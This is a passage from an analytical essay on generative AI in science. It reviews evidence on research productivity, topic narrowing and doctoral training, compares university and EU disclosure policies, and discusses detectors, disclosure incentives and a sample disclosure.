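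The main evidence on the first chatbots comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, who analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They used software to judge from each abstract's wording whether a language model had helped to write it, and dated an author's adoption of AI from the first flagged abstract. After adoption, authors posted 36.2% more papers than comparable non-users on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 59.8% more on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Gains ranged from 23.7% for researchers on arXiv with Caucasian names working in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for researchers on bioRxiv with Asian names working in Asia. This pattern would make sense if much of the benefit was help with writing in English.

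Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating AI adoption from a researcher's first flagged abstract can make output appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose a researcher's monthly output varies randomly around a constant average, and the software flags 30% of abstracts at random. The month before her first flag has no flagged papers by definition, and months without flagged papers tend to have fewer papers overall. Her output in that month will be 30% below normal on average, so her later months, though normal, will look 43% higher by comparison.

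The problem shows up in real data too. Renault and colleagues found a rise of 0.36 on the study's logarithmic scale when they used an AI detector. When they instead searched for the words "data", "paper" or "find", the rise was 0.37, although starting to use those words does not plausibly make people more productive.

In a reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accepted that the distortion was real but found that an association remained in four designs where it could not bias the result. One compared the output of researchers whose abstracts the software had flagged in 2023 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. Their output rose by 17.3%, or 25.1% under a stricter definition of AI assistance, while the same comparison on data from before ChatGPT showed no rise. This design has no control group, so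 general growth in publishing could explain part of the increase. A deliberately cautious design, which counted future adopters among the controls, gave a rise of about 7%. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused any of these increases. Researchers who used early chatbots probably did produce somewhat more, but much less than the original figures suggested.

Total output is easier to measure because nobody has to detect AI use. Contaldi (2026) found that arXiv submissions outside computer science grew by about 8% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, which was the archive's usual rate, so chatbots had no visible effect on the total. This is compatible with the smaller estimates for individuals. If a fifth of authors each wrote 20% more, the total would rise by only 4%, spread over several years.

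From December 2025, shortly after companies released AI agents that could work autonomously for long stretches, submissions outside computer science ran 17% above trend. In mathematics they more than doubled, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. The timing suggests that agents were responsible, although submission counts cannot show which papers involved them or whether the papers were any good. But in the only survey Contaldi could find, mathematicians were the least likely to have taken up a popular coding agent, even though their output rose the most. He suggests that the increase depends on whether AI can do a field's central work, and mathematicians can do theirs entirely at a desk.

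Under Contaldi's direction, an AI agent retrieved the data, ran the analysis and drafted the text for his paper in less than four hours. He estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a working week.

### What a polished paper tells an evaluator

Castellacci and colleagues compare the first of their three problems to the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will not pay extra for a good one, so owners of good cars stop selling them. Similarly, a hiring committee reads a candidate's papers partly to predict her future work, and the papers are a worse guide if AI did the hard parts. The committee might unknowingly choose a skilled user of AI over a skilled researcher.

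One might argue that science exists to produce knowledge, so a hiring committee should not care how a candidate produces it. Castellacci and colleagues accept this only in part, because universities also certify expertise and need to predict who will have it. The argument seems stronger than they allow. The successful candidate will still have AI in the job, so what she achieved with it may be a fair guide to what she will achieve there. The prediction fails when AI has made up for her lack of an ability that the job still requires, such as noticing that an analysis is wrong.

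There is some evidence that sophisticated prose, once a rough sign of careful work, now often misleads evaluators. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each abstract from the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether the paper had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference.

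However, the referees in these data gave the elaborate AI-assisted papers lower scores. They may have seen that the research was weak, or they may have recognised a chatbot's style and marked it down, in which case publication is a poor measure of quality here. Either way, evaluators still seem able to judge papers, but without elaborate writing as a shortcut. Losing that shortcut matters when submissions are rising, because careful reading takes time. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on an author's reputation and institution instead, which would cancel some of the benefit to researchers who write in a second language.

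Castellacci and colleagues want disclosure of AI use to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. They would set the amount of detail required by multiplying the chance that an error goes unnoticed by the damage it would do. A researcher who used AI to polish her English would only have to declare it, but one who used it for statistical analysis would have to document what the AI did.

Authors have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. The paper cites figures showing that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose the use of a language model, and that disclosing AI assistance lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. It expresses hope that disclosure will come to signal rigour, as registering a clinical trial in advance eventually did. It concedes that if the penalty persists even after journals require and display disclosure statements, this part of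 its framework would have to rely on audits instead.

### A cost that nobody has reason to avoid

An example with invented numbers illustrates the second problem. A field has 100 researchers, and a tool is worth 3 units to each researcher who uses it. Each user also does 5 units of harm to the field, perhaps by crowding into popular topics or adding to the papers that everyone must sift through. That harm is spread evenly, so each of the 100 researchers bears 0.05 units of it.

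A researcher who adopts the tool gains 3, and her own share of the harm she causes is only 0.05. Adopting leaves her 2.95 better off whatever the others do, so she adopts, and so does everybody else. Each researcher then gains 3 but bears 0.05 of harm from each of the 100 adopters, a total of 5, and ends up at minus 2. A researcher who gave up the tool on her own would be even worse off, at minus 4.95, because she would lose the gain of 3 and avoid only 0.05 of the harm.

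When 20 people use the tool, each user is 2 ahead and each of the 80 non-users is 1 behind. Users stay ahead until there are 60 of them. A survey of early adopters would therefore find them satisfied and reveal no problem, because they are ahead.

The bad outcome depends on the harm being larger than the gain. If each user did only 2 units of harm, everyone would still adopt AI, and everyone would finish 1 unit ahead. So somebody has to measure the harms of AI that its users do not bear, not just point out that they exist.

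Economists say a cost is internalised when the person who causes it has to take it into account. A charge of 5 for each use of the tool would stop a researcher who gained 3 from it but not one who gained 8, whereas a ban would stop both.

Castellacci and colleagues are much vaguer about how to counter the narrowing of knowledge in research than they are about disclosure. None of the four principles in their framework is mainly about narrowing. Disclosure and differentiated training address evaluation and skill. "Narrative" concerns how the research community describes AI to funders and the public, so that governments do not treat a surge in papers as a reason to cut budgets. Proportionality is meant to keep the rules from burdening poorer institutions most. The remedy they come closest to offering is that research assessment give weight to things AI does not inflate, such as replication,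 shared data and code, and use outside academia. This would reduce the reward for publishing more papers, but it would not direct researchers to neglected topics.

Even the number of papers is hard to control without knowing why it is growing. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, partly in response to people who submitted very large numbers. Contaldi found that about two thirds of the growth in mathematics papers came from more authors, and only 18% from each author writing more. He saw no clear fall in submissions in the first three weeks of the limit.

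### Is research narrowing?

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with a model that places papers on similar subjects close together in an abstract space. They then measured how much of the space different samples of papers covered. The typical sample of AI papers covered 4.63% less than the typical sample of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, so the work tended to gather around a few popular results without developing into a connected field. Scientists' use of AI across topics was related to the availability of data, but had almost nothing to do with funding priorities or a topic's initial impact.

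Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but their comparison of two groups of papers cannot show that. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, and adding a slightly narrower group of papers to a literature does not make the literature narrower. The range would shrink only if AI drew researchers away from other topics. This may well be happening, given how much better AI users do in their careers.

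Kusumegi and colleagues found that early chatbots, if anything, broadened what researchers read. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate than before, relative to those who came through Google. Authors who adopted AI were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months newer and slightly less famous. Renault's objection about dates concerns the number of papers people write, so it does not undermine this result in the same way. In contrast, the papers in which Zhao and colleagues found fabricated references favoured highly cited authors, perhaps because the people who wrote them had not checked the model's output.

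The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Hao and colleagues measured which subjects people work on, mostly with older AI, while Kusumegi and colleagues measured what people read and cite. Every researcher can also read more widely while the field becomes more uniform. If a chatbot recommends the same obscure book to everyone, it makes each bibliography more varied but also more like the others.

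A more direct test is to look at the ideas AI proposes. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. They extracted the puzzle each preprint addressed and asked 26 language models to suggest hypotheses, without showing them the authors' own. They then sent authors five of the hypotheses suggested for their paper. In all, 5,259 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings, covering each hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue it.

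The variety of the hypotheses depended on the type of model. The 19 chat models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered without a separate reasoning stage, and their suggestions tended to resemble one another. The seven reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, work through a problem before answering, and their hypotheses were as diverse as those of the human authors. All 26 models date from before 2026, so the study does not cover the ones that researchers are most likely to use now. Still, the difference between the two types shows that findings from one set of models may not apply to AI in general.

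Even with reasoning, models rarely proposed a null hypothesis, by which Bao and colleagues mean a prediction that an expected effect is absent. For the Raynaud's group, one might be that fish oil makes no difference to how often patients have attacks. Human authors proposed null hypotheses in only 0.8% of papers, but every model proposed them far less often, including those that could search the web. When the human authors had proposed one, there was a 90.6% chance that none of the models had. Models also tended not to reject ideas when asked to judge them, which matters to any funder considering using them to assess proposals.

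The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the human hypotheses came from finished papers, whose authors could draw on experience and early results that no model had. The absolute difference is also small, at fewer than eight papers per thousand. But null hypotheses are valuable out of proportion to their number, because a well-tested one can save other groups years of work on an effect that isn't there.

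Even if a reasoning model suggests varied ideas, scientists may still narrow the range when they choose which to pursue. A hypothesis's apparent probability influenced their willingness to pursue it more than twice as much as its apparent novelty did, and they favoured ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues suggest that this could explain how fields contract even when the models are diverse. Researchers would receive a wide range of ideas but pick the familiar ones, and a better model would not change that.

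Bao and colleagues also looked for signs of this in 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that reported no null result or expectation had been falling before ChatGPT's release, and rose afterwards. In medicine, the range of topics also narrowed after briefly widening. These trends fit the survey, but the team does not claim that AI caused them. If researchers moved towards subjects with plenty of data, for example, null results would become rarer anyway, since large samples make small effects easier to detect.

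### Would scientists notice?

In March 2024, before any of this evidence was available, anthropologist Lisa Messeri and psychologist M. J. Crockett argued in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI could narrow science without scientists realising. They based their argument on earlier research and made no new measurements.

It starts from the fact that nobody can know everything, so scientists rely on one another's expertise. This has a known side effect, which is that people mistake knowledge they have access to for knowledge they possess. In experiments that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who searched the internet for explanations went on to overestimate their own understanding. AI seems tireless and objective, so scientists are likely to trust it, and the more they rely on it, the more they risk believing that they understand things they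 do not. Messeri and Crockett describe three of these "illusions of understanding":

- **Explanatory depth.** A researcher whose model predicts accurately which patients will respond to a drug may believe that she knows why they respond.
- **Exploratory breadth.** Scientists may take the hypotheses that AI is good at testing for all the hypotheses worth testing. Questions that need long interviews or close attention to context would drop out of view.
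- **Objectivity.** Scientists may believe that AI has no point of view, or that it represents every point of view, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

They compare the result to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient until the wrong pest arrives.

The later evidence bears mainly on the illusion of exploratory breadth, in which the range of research shrinks but scientists think it has not. The concentration of AI papers on data-rich subjects and the shortage of null hypotheses support the claim that the range is shrinking, while the wider reading of chatbot users and the diversity of reasoning models count against it. Hao, Kusumegi, Bao and their colleagues did not ask scientists how much of their field they believed they had covered, so the mistaken belief, which is the actual illusion, remains a conjecture.

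Messeri and Crockett also claim that more sophisticated models cannot remove these illusions. Bao's results suggest that this is too strong for the narrowing itself, because reasoning models closed the gap in diversity without any change in the scientists. But Messeri and Crockett may be right to expect that researchers will trust better tools more uncritically. A researcher who receives twenty varied hypotheses has more reason to think she has seen them all, and would be less likely to notice that none of them was a null hypothesis.

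They do not oppose every use of AI, and think the risks may be low when a researcher uses it for routine tasks or to write code that she could have written herself with enough time. An experienced programmer could have written the code, but a first-year doctoral student often couldn't, and she may never learn to if AI always writes it for her.

### Who learns to do research

The third problem that Castellacci and colleagues describe is that AI can keep doctoral students from learning to do research. Students learn to write by writing and to program by finding their own mistakes, so those who have AI do this work can produce a good thesis chapter without becoming good researchers. Castellacci and colleagues argue that generative AI differs from calculators, which raised similar fears but did not ruin mathematics. A calculator takes over one narrow procedure, whereas generative AI can take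 over writing, reading and analysis, which are most of what a doctorate teaches. They recommend guidance on which tasks students may delegate at each stage. The guidance should also cover how students use AI, since experiments suggest that asking it for explanations helps learning and asking it for solutions does not.

A more basic problem may be that some students never get a place on a research team. Hao and colleagues found that teams on papers that used AI had 1.33 fewer members on average than teams on other papers. Most of the difference was in junior scientists, who averaged 1.99 per team instead of 2.89, while established scientists averaged 3.58 instead of 4.01. Junior scientists who used AI were more likely than others to go on to lead a team, so it seems to have helped those who got a place.

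Since AI agents became available, more people have been publishing alone. Mathematics papers with a single author rose from 1,142 in September 2025 to 3,049 in September 2026, or from 29% to 37% of the total. In quantitative biology, Contaldi found that single-author papers increased by 44% over the first nine months of the year even though the field's total output fell. Experimental particle physics, where large collaborations run the instruments, had no similar increase.

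Submission records do not include career stage, so the new solo authors might be professors who no longer need students' help or students working without a supervisor. Contaldi raises the first possibility as an open question. If it is true, guidance on how students should use AI will not be enough, because it assumes that supervisors still have a reason to bring students onto their projects. Universities would have to preserve places for students as well as tasks for them to do, and pay for students even when an agent could do their immediate work more cheaply.

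## Institutional policies and disclosure rules

Researchers have little reason to consider the burdens that their use of AI places on other people, and rules are the usual remedy for that kind of problem. An AI policy typically lists permitted uses, assigns responsibility for the results, requires researchers to disclose what AI did, and sets consequences for violations.

Suppose the student on the Raynaud's project wants a language model to sort her sixty patient interviews. If the university's policy works, she learns from it that she may put confidential transcripts into a model as long as she uses a tool the university has approved. She and her supervisor know that they are responsible for the themes the model finds. They explain in their paper what the model did, so readers who doubt the themes know what to check. If they conceal the model's role, the university investigates.

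Policies on AI use can fail at several points. A student who uses AI in her research may find no rule on it, or only one about undergraduate essays. Her supervisor may be responsible for an analysis he doesn't know how to check. She may not disclose her use because she thinks it too minor to count, or because she fears that reviewers will mark the paper down. If nobody can tell, she will face no consequences.

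A disclosure helps a reader only if the researcher finds the rule, understands it, follows it and reports her AI use accurately, and the reader then looks at the report. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### What British universities have published

*Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use* (Uttley, 2026), written for the UK Committee on Research Integrity, examined 44 British universities and 23 national bodies, including funders, academies and learned societies. At 27 of the universities (61%), the guidance centred on teaching and student assessment. Twelve (27%) had guidance specifically for research. Six (14%) told researchers what they could do with AI and also gave them detailed help in becoming competent with it. Only one had a position statement, a strategy, a policy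 and detailed guidance that fitted together. Some universities are counted in more than one of these groups.

Uttley read only the policies that an open web search could find in September 2025. Some universities keep their policies behind a staff login, so the true share with rules for research was probably above 27%, and it may have risen in the more than a year since then. Collaborators at other universities and patients deciding whether to give an interview cannot read a policy that requires a staff login.

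Guidance on AI written for teaching doesn't work well for research. Teachers mainly need to know whether students did the work themselves, because an essay is meant to show what they can do. Readers of a research paper mainly need to know whether the result is right and whether others can check it. A university that applied its essay rules to research would watch the wording of papers closely and could easily miss that an AI agent had cleaned the data.

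The policies agree that humans are accountable for the work, researchers must declare substantial use of AI, software cannot be an author, and reviewers may not use AI on confidential manuscripts. But Uttley found that departments within the same university sometimes applied its rules differently. National bodies also tended to present AI as an opportunity, while universities wrote mainly about misconduct and data protection. As a result, a researcher's funder may urge her to adopt AI while her employer mostly warns her about it.

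Uttley found little in the university guidance about entry-level research jobs, fair access to training, or working conditions in the AI industry. These policies therefore mostly govern how individual researchers use AI tools, and largely omit the effects of thousands of researchers adopting the same tools.

### The European guidelines

Because local rules were multiplying in Europe, the European Research Area Forum, where governments, the European Commission and research organisations meet, wrote common ones. The fourth edition of the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) appeared in October. The guidelines are non-binding, and the law and the specific requirements of institutions and funders take precedence. Their four principles are that researchers should always consider whether AI is the right tool for the task, that researchers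 and their institutions remain accountable, that confidentiality is "non-negotiable", and that trust depends on transparency and disclosure.

The European Commission's May edition took its four principles directly from the European code of conduct. The October principles are easier to act on and give more prominence to whether to use AI at all, a question the May edition raised mainly as a way to limit environmental harm. Selbst and colleagues recommend that designers ask that question first, and the AI Accountability Lab requires its members to answer it in writing.

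The May edition set out the duties in detail. Researchers were to:

- take responsibility for everything they produce with AI, and check its references and summaries;
- report the tools they had used substantially, and discuss those tools' limitations;
- keep unpublished work out of external systems unless they had assurances that nobody would reuse it, and keep other people's personal data out unless they had consent or another lawful basis;
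- respect copyright and data protection law, including when a model's output contains somebody else's ideas or personal details;
- keep learning how to use the tools;
- refrain from substantial use in sensitive work such as peer review.

Research organisations are also to train people at every career level, including research managers and support staff, keep track of how their staff use AI, and consult them openly about the rules. Where possible, they are to run AI tools under their own control. They are also to create an atmosphere in which researchers can disclose AI use without negative consequences. These duties go further than the European code, which gives no role to the offices that buy and run software. But they fall on the organisation as a whole, so each university still has to decide which office will carry them out.

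The European Commission's *Updated guidance on generative AI in research* described the May revision of the guidelines as "targeted and technical", but the Commission called the October edition the most comprehensive update since the guidelines first appeared in 2024. The October edition adds guidance on AI agents because, according to the Commission, greater autonomy makes oversight, accountability and reliability more important. It also expands the guidance on peer review and on judging funding proposals.

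The May duties needed revising because they suit a researcher who chooses what to upload, receives an answer and checks it. If the Raynaud's group lets an agent work in its project folder, the agent may send a transcript to an outside service as one step in a longer task, without anyone deciding to upload it. Reporting the tool's name, version and date would reveal little about an analysis in which the agent made two hundred choices. The group would have to control what the agent could access and keep a log of its actions. Any university that copied the May wording into its own policy now has a policy written for chatbots rather than agents.

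The two editions appeared only five months apart, and many university committees would struggle to revise a policy that quickly. Researchers on a three-year project could begin under one set of expectations and publish under another. The guidelines become binding only when someone with authority adopts them, and the May edition recommended that organisations build them into their own rules on good research practice.

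### How much use is substantial?

Nearly every policy calls for researchers to declare substantial use of AI, but definitions of substantial use vary. Uttley found that some British institutions limited the term to interpretation and analysis, while others required disclosure of any AI-assisted content beyond basic proofreading. Some wanted researchers to disclose the tools, prompts and outputs, and others accepted a brief acknowledgement.

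Under the European guidelines of May 2026, substantial uses of AI were those that could shape the research, such as reviewing the literature, forming hypotheses and interpreting an analysis, but not basic editorial support. *The Transparency Paradox* (BaHammam, 2025) proposes four levels of disclosure, which rise with AI's intellectual contribution. The table shows whether a researcher would have to disclose four common uses under each approach.

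| Use of AI | Stricter UK policies | Looser UK policies | European guidelines, May 2026 | BaHammam's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | No | No | No | No |
| Rewriting paragraphs for clarity | Yes | No | Probably not | Brief acknowledgement |
| Synthesising the literature | Yes | Unclear | Usually | Detailed report |
| Interpreting results | Yes | Yes | Usually | Full documentation |

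Disclosure rules differ most on uses of AI between the minor and the substantial, which include much everyday use. A paper with authors at three universities could be subject to three disclosure thresholds, plus the journal's own. Even a single threshold can be hard to apply. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals require disclosure when AI has helped to revise or edit a text but not when it has checked the grammar. A researcher who asks a model to correct her English will often get both kinds of change in one paragraph.

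Disclosure may be more useful when it describes how AI affected the research. *Disclosure is not documentation* argues that readers need to know what the researcher asked the system to do, what material she gave it, how she evaluated the output, and whether it influenced the argument or findings. The tool's name is much less informative because the same chatbot can be used to fix a comma or invent a hypothesis.

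### How often researchers disclose

Very few published papers disclose any use of AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, usually one that required disclosure. The use of AI in writing rose sharply, with no significant difference between journals with and without a policy. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or about 0.1%, explicitly disclosed AI use.

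The title criticises the policies partly for failing to limit AI use, which most of them did not attempt. A rule that requires disclosure permits AI, so rising use does not show that the rule failed. The finding that only 76 papers disclosed AI use is stronger evidence against the policies, although the 0.1% figure overstates the problem because many of the other authors had nothing to disclose. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), one in 40 of the papers that the team suspected of AI writing disclosed it. The count would also miss anyone who told the journal privately on a submission form. He and Bu saw disclosure increasing and suggested to The Scientist that the policies were helping.

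Other counts of disclosure are higher but still low. BaHammam cites a review of 1,998 radiology papers in Elsevier journals, of which 34 (1.7%) acknowledged using a language model, mostly for minor language edits. The best test of a compulsory question comes from the BMJ Group, a medical publisher that now requires authors to answer one about AI. Kent Hospitals describes a study by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues of 25,114 submissions to 49 BMJ journals in 2024, after the requirement began. Enago, which sells services to authors, reports a disclosure rate of 5.7% for biomedical manuscripts, apparently from the same study.

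The actual rate of use is uncertain, but it was probably well above 5.7%. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers, which BaHammam also cites, 28% had used AI to edit a manuscript, and most of those who had used AI had not disclosed it. A compulsory question probably helps, but if these figures are even roughly comparable, most people who used AI still did not answer yes.

### The cost of honesty

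Researchers who don't disclose AI use often have reasons other than dishonesty. In *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, Heaton (2026) reports an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers. Support for disclosure was strong, but 74% were unclear about which uses they should disclose, 44% feared that disclosure would harm how others saw their work, and only 36% kept records of their AI use. One respondent admitted trying to make any AI use "undetectable" because they were unsure what to declare.

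The figure for records may matter most. If a researcher uses a model on and off for a year without keeping a record, she cannot accurately complete a detailed disclosure form at submission, however honest she is.

The survey's respondents probably overstated how careful they are, since people answering a publisher's questions about good practice may well describe their best habits. In the survey, 80% said that they always cross-checked AI output, whereas many authors in the much smaller survey by Xu and colleagues admitted to pasting in references without checking them. Overstatement is less of a worry for the 74% who reported being confused, since few people would pretend to be.

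The fear of harm has some basis, but the evidence for it is weaker than the literature suggests. BaHammam gives the same 0.32-point penalty that Castellacci and colleagues cited, and also describes it as a loss of perceived manuscript quality, but his article is an editorial without new data. The number comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues (2024), in which readers rated argumentative essays. None of them judged a clinical trial or a proof, where a reviewer can rely much more on methods and evidence than on prose. The experiment shows that disclosure can lower a reader's opinion of identical text, but it didn't measure how much disclosure lowers a reviewer's opinion of a research paper.

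Some of the experiment's findings may still apply to journal review. Readers judged disclosed AI drafts more harshly than disclosed AI edits, and readers who were confident in their own writing were harsher than those who were not. Experienced academics tend to be confident writers, so journal reviewers could be harsher than the average essay reader. Schilke and Reimann (2025), discussed in SciELO's *The transparency paradox when using generative AI in academic research*, also found that disclosing AI use erodes trust.

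When a disclosure rule is rarely enforced, even a small penalty for disclosing AI use can give authors a reason to conceal it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure lowers a paper's chance of acceptance from 30% to 27%, and that journals catch one concealed use in a thousand. An author who discloses then loses 0.03 of an accepted paper on average. To match that loss, the punishment for concealment would have to be as bad as losing 30 papers, because a thousandth of 30 is 0.03. If disclosure did not lower the chance of acceptance, almost any punishment would be enough to deter concealment.

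Few researchers make this calculation, and many would follow a clear rule even if it disadvantaged them. But when the rule is vague, an honest researcher can decide that her use was not substantial, and she has every incentive to do so. In the *Nature* survey, 35% of respondents thought it acceptable to edit a paper with AI without disclosing it, so they would not consider non-disclosure a breach.

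Researchers are also reluctant to disclose AI use when few others do. When one paper in a thousand mentions AI, the mention makes its authors look unusual, and reviewers may take it as a warning, so each author would prefer to wait until everyone else has started. If every paper contained the same section on AI, including one would not make a paper stand out, and reviewers could focus on what the section contained.

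The effort of disclosure is another deterrent. Some policies ask for every prompt and output. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* points out that even modest use over a typical writing project can produce hundreds of prompts. The author would have to find them, remove private material, anonymise the rest for peer review and organise it into a readable form. This could take many hours and would add nothing to the paper, so some otherwise honest researchers would probably declare that they had not used AI. Requiring full disclosure could therefore produce less information than requiring only some.

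### Standard forms or detection software

Institutions that distrust voluntary statements can require everyone to complete a standard form, or they can run software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. The software has the apparent advantage of not relying on the author's honesty.

Detectors work better on large collections of text than on individual documents. BaHammam cites an analysis of reviews for AI conferences which estimated that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. Words such as "meticulous" and "commendable" had become many times more common. These patterns are good evidence of AI use across thousands of reviews, but they can't reliably show whether a particular reviewer used AI, since that person may have used such words for years.

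Suppose 300 of a university's 1,000 papers contain undisclosed AI writing, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the other 700. It will flag 240 papers correctly and 35 wrongly, so about one accusation in eight will be false. The university can check a fabricated reference against its library's holdings, but an author has no comparable way to prove that she wrote a paragraph herself unless she kept her drafts.

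Uttley found broad concern among British institutions that detectors disproportionately flag authors who are not native speakers of English. Many institutions prohibit the software and prefer to have a person review a suspected breach and discuss it with the researcher. This approach seems right. Uttley's review gives no error rates for current detectors, but even a better detector would examine only prose, where the most consequential uses of AI may leave no trace. It could flag an author who polished her English with a chatbot but would pass one who let an agent choose the statistical model and then wrote the paper without AI.

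A compulsory form can ask about those uses directly. Authors who used AI must then either report it or give a false answer, and some who would skip an optional statement will not lie. Completing the form carries no stigma because everyone has to do it. However, the form relies on authors to answer truthfully, and the BMJ figures suggest that many will not, or will not realise that the question applies to them.

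The question "Did you use AI?" leaves each author to decide how much use counts. It would be better to ask separately whether the author used AI to search the literature, collect or alter data, write analysis code, interpret results or draft text, with further questions only where the answer is yes. A university could then ask a small random sample of authors for their records, as a tax office does. Such audits would give authors a reason to keep records and, unlike detectors, would not depend on prose style. No study has yet shown that combining specific questions with audits works, but the combination addresses more of the known causes of non-disclosure than a detector does.

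*Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini et al., 2025) makes a reasonable case for leaving help with writing out of the requirement. This would spare authors from having to reveal that they write in a second language, and it would shorten the form. But a model asked to improve the flow of a paragraph can change what the paragraph claims, for example by turning "fish oil may reduce attacks" into "fish oil reduces attacks". As a compromise, a journal could ask about help with writing but withhold the answer from reviewers until they had scored the paper. Reviewers would still need an account of the analysis before scoring, in order to judge the result.

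Publishers are still changing their rules. In response to its survey, Oxford University Press issued a policy on what to disclose in journal manuscripts and new guidelines asking authors to be open about "any significant use" of AI. The PLOS Medicine Staff Editors (2026) announced revisions on 2 December in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*. Work on a global reporting standard continues, and a shared form would spare authors from learning a new disclosure threshold for each journal.

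### A disclosure that readers can check

The University of Edinburgh's *Disclosure & Transparency* asks researchers to name the tool and its purpose, provide a basic audit trail and confirm human oversight. For the Raynaud's interviews, a short disclosure along those lines might read as follows:

> In October 2026 we used a language model on the university's own server to code 60 interview transcripts for the presence or absence of eight themes. Two of us had defined the themes beforehand. S.K. coded 20 randomly chosen transcripts without seeing the model's output, and her codes differed from the model's in 12 of 160 cases. She then reviewed the model's 320 codes for the other 40 transcripts and changed 9. Our results use the corrected codes. The supplement gives the model's name and version, our instructions, its original output and every change. S.K. and A.M. are responsible for the analysis.

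Most of this would fit in the methods section of any paper, and it lets readers assess how AI may have affected the findings. When S.K. worked without seeing the model's answers, she disagreed with 7.5% of them. At that rate, she would have changed about 24 of the remaining 320 decisions, but she changed only 9. She most likely deferred to the model when she could see its answers. A reviewer could ask her to code another 20 transcripts blind, and readers should treat the themes in the other 40 as less certain.

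The supplement would also show whether the disagreements clustered in one theme, such as patients' accounts of losing work, which would matter more than scattered mistakes. The ethics committee could check the mention of the university's server against the promises in the consent form. Another group could use the same model, if it was still available, with the same instructions on its own interviews.

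The transcripts are confidential, so an outsider still could not judge whether any particular decision was right. Nobody could confirm that S.K. did the first 20 without looking. An audit could check the dates on her files, but only if she had kept them.

The group could instead have written that "AI tools assisted with data analysis under human oversight". This would satisfy a policy that accepts brief acknowledgements, but it would give readers nothing to check and hide the awkward difference between 24 and 9. If reviewers treat that difference as a reason to reject the paper rather than a problem to fix, the group will learn to write the vaguer sentence next time.

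## Training researchers and keeping their skills

Most rules on AI tell researchers to check its output, which requires skills that someone has to teach and that heavy use of AI may weaken. In the sample disclosure for the Raynaud's interviews, for example, S.K. could measure how often the model's codes differed from hers because she knew how to code an interview herself. A colleague who had always left coding to a model could not have made that comparison.

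Training can have three aims: operating a tool, judging its output, and keeping the ability to do the work without it. The training needed for each aim depends on the person's job. The technician in the table photographs the small blood vessels at the base of patients' fingernails and uses AI software to measure them.

| | Operating the tool | Judging its output | Doing the work without it |
|---|---|---|---|
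| Doctoral student | Gives a model a clear task and only the data that the consent form allows | Notices that an analysis has ignored smoking | Plans and runs a simple analysis alone and can defend each step |
| Supervisor | Knows what the group's tools can do and which files they can reach | Picks the riskiest steps of a student's analysis and finds the errors in them | Can still teach the method, and can tell the student's understanding from the model's |
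| Technician | Sets up the software and records its version | Recognises a false reading from a blurred image or a cold room | Measures vessels by hand when the software fails, or to test an update |

Operating a tool is the quickest of these skills to teach, but it also goes out of date the fastest. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) describes a 45-minute lesson in writing prompts. Judging a tool's output takes longer to learn because it requires knowledge of the subject. Wessel, Feitosa and Kochanthara argue in *The Competence Crisis* (2026) that checking AI's work requires "deeper technical understanding, not less". They draw on a survey of software engineering researchers in which mentors feared that their students would lose deep skills by relying on AI.

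People often need the skill to produce a piece of work in order to check it, but not always. A technician can test new software on images she has already measured, even if she could not have written the code. A university therefore doesn't have to preserve every skill that AI can replace, only those needed for checking and those it would need if a tool failed or its supplier withdrew it.

### Learning to program with a model

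*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments on whether people still learn a skill when a model can do the exercises for them. The subjects were students at a German university, most of whom had never used the programming language Python. Each student took a 20-question test, spent 45 minutes on 24 short lessons with an exercise in each, and then took a similar test. A randomly chosen group could consult GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, during the lessons but not the tests.

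In the first experiment (107 participants), students with the model improved by 5.4 questions and those without it by 4.8. In the second (69 participants), the gains were 5.0 and 4.2. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the model may still have had an effect. After adjusting for students' backgrounds, the estimated benefit in the second experiment was 0.96 questions, with a standard error of 0.91, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of almost one question to a gain of almost three.

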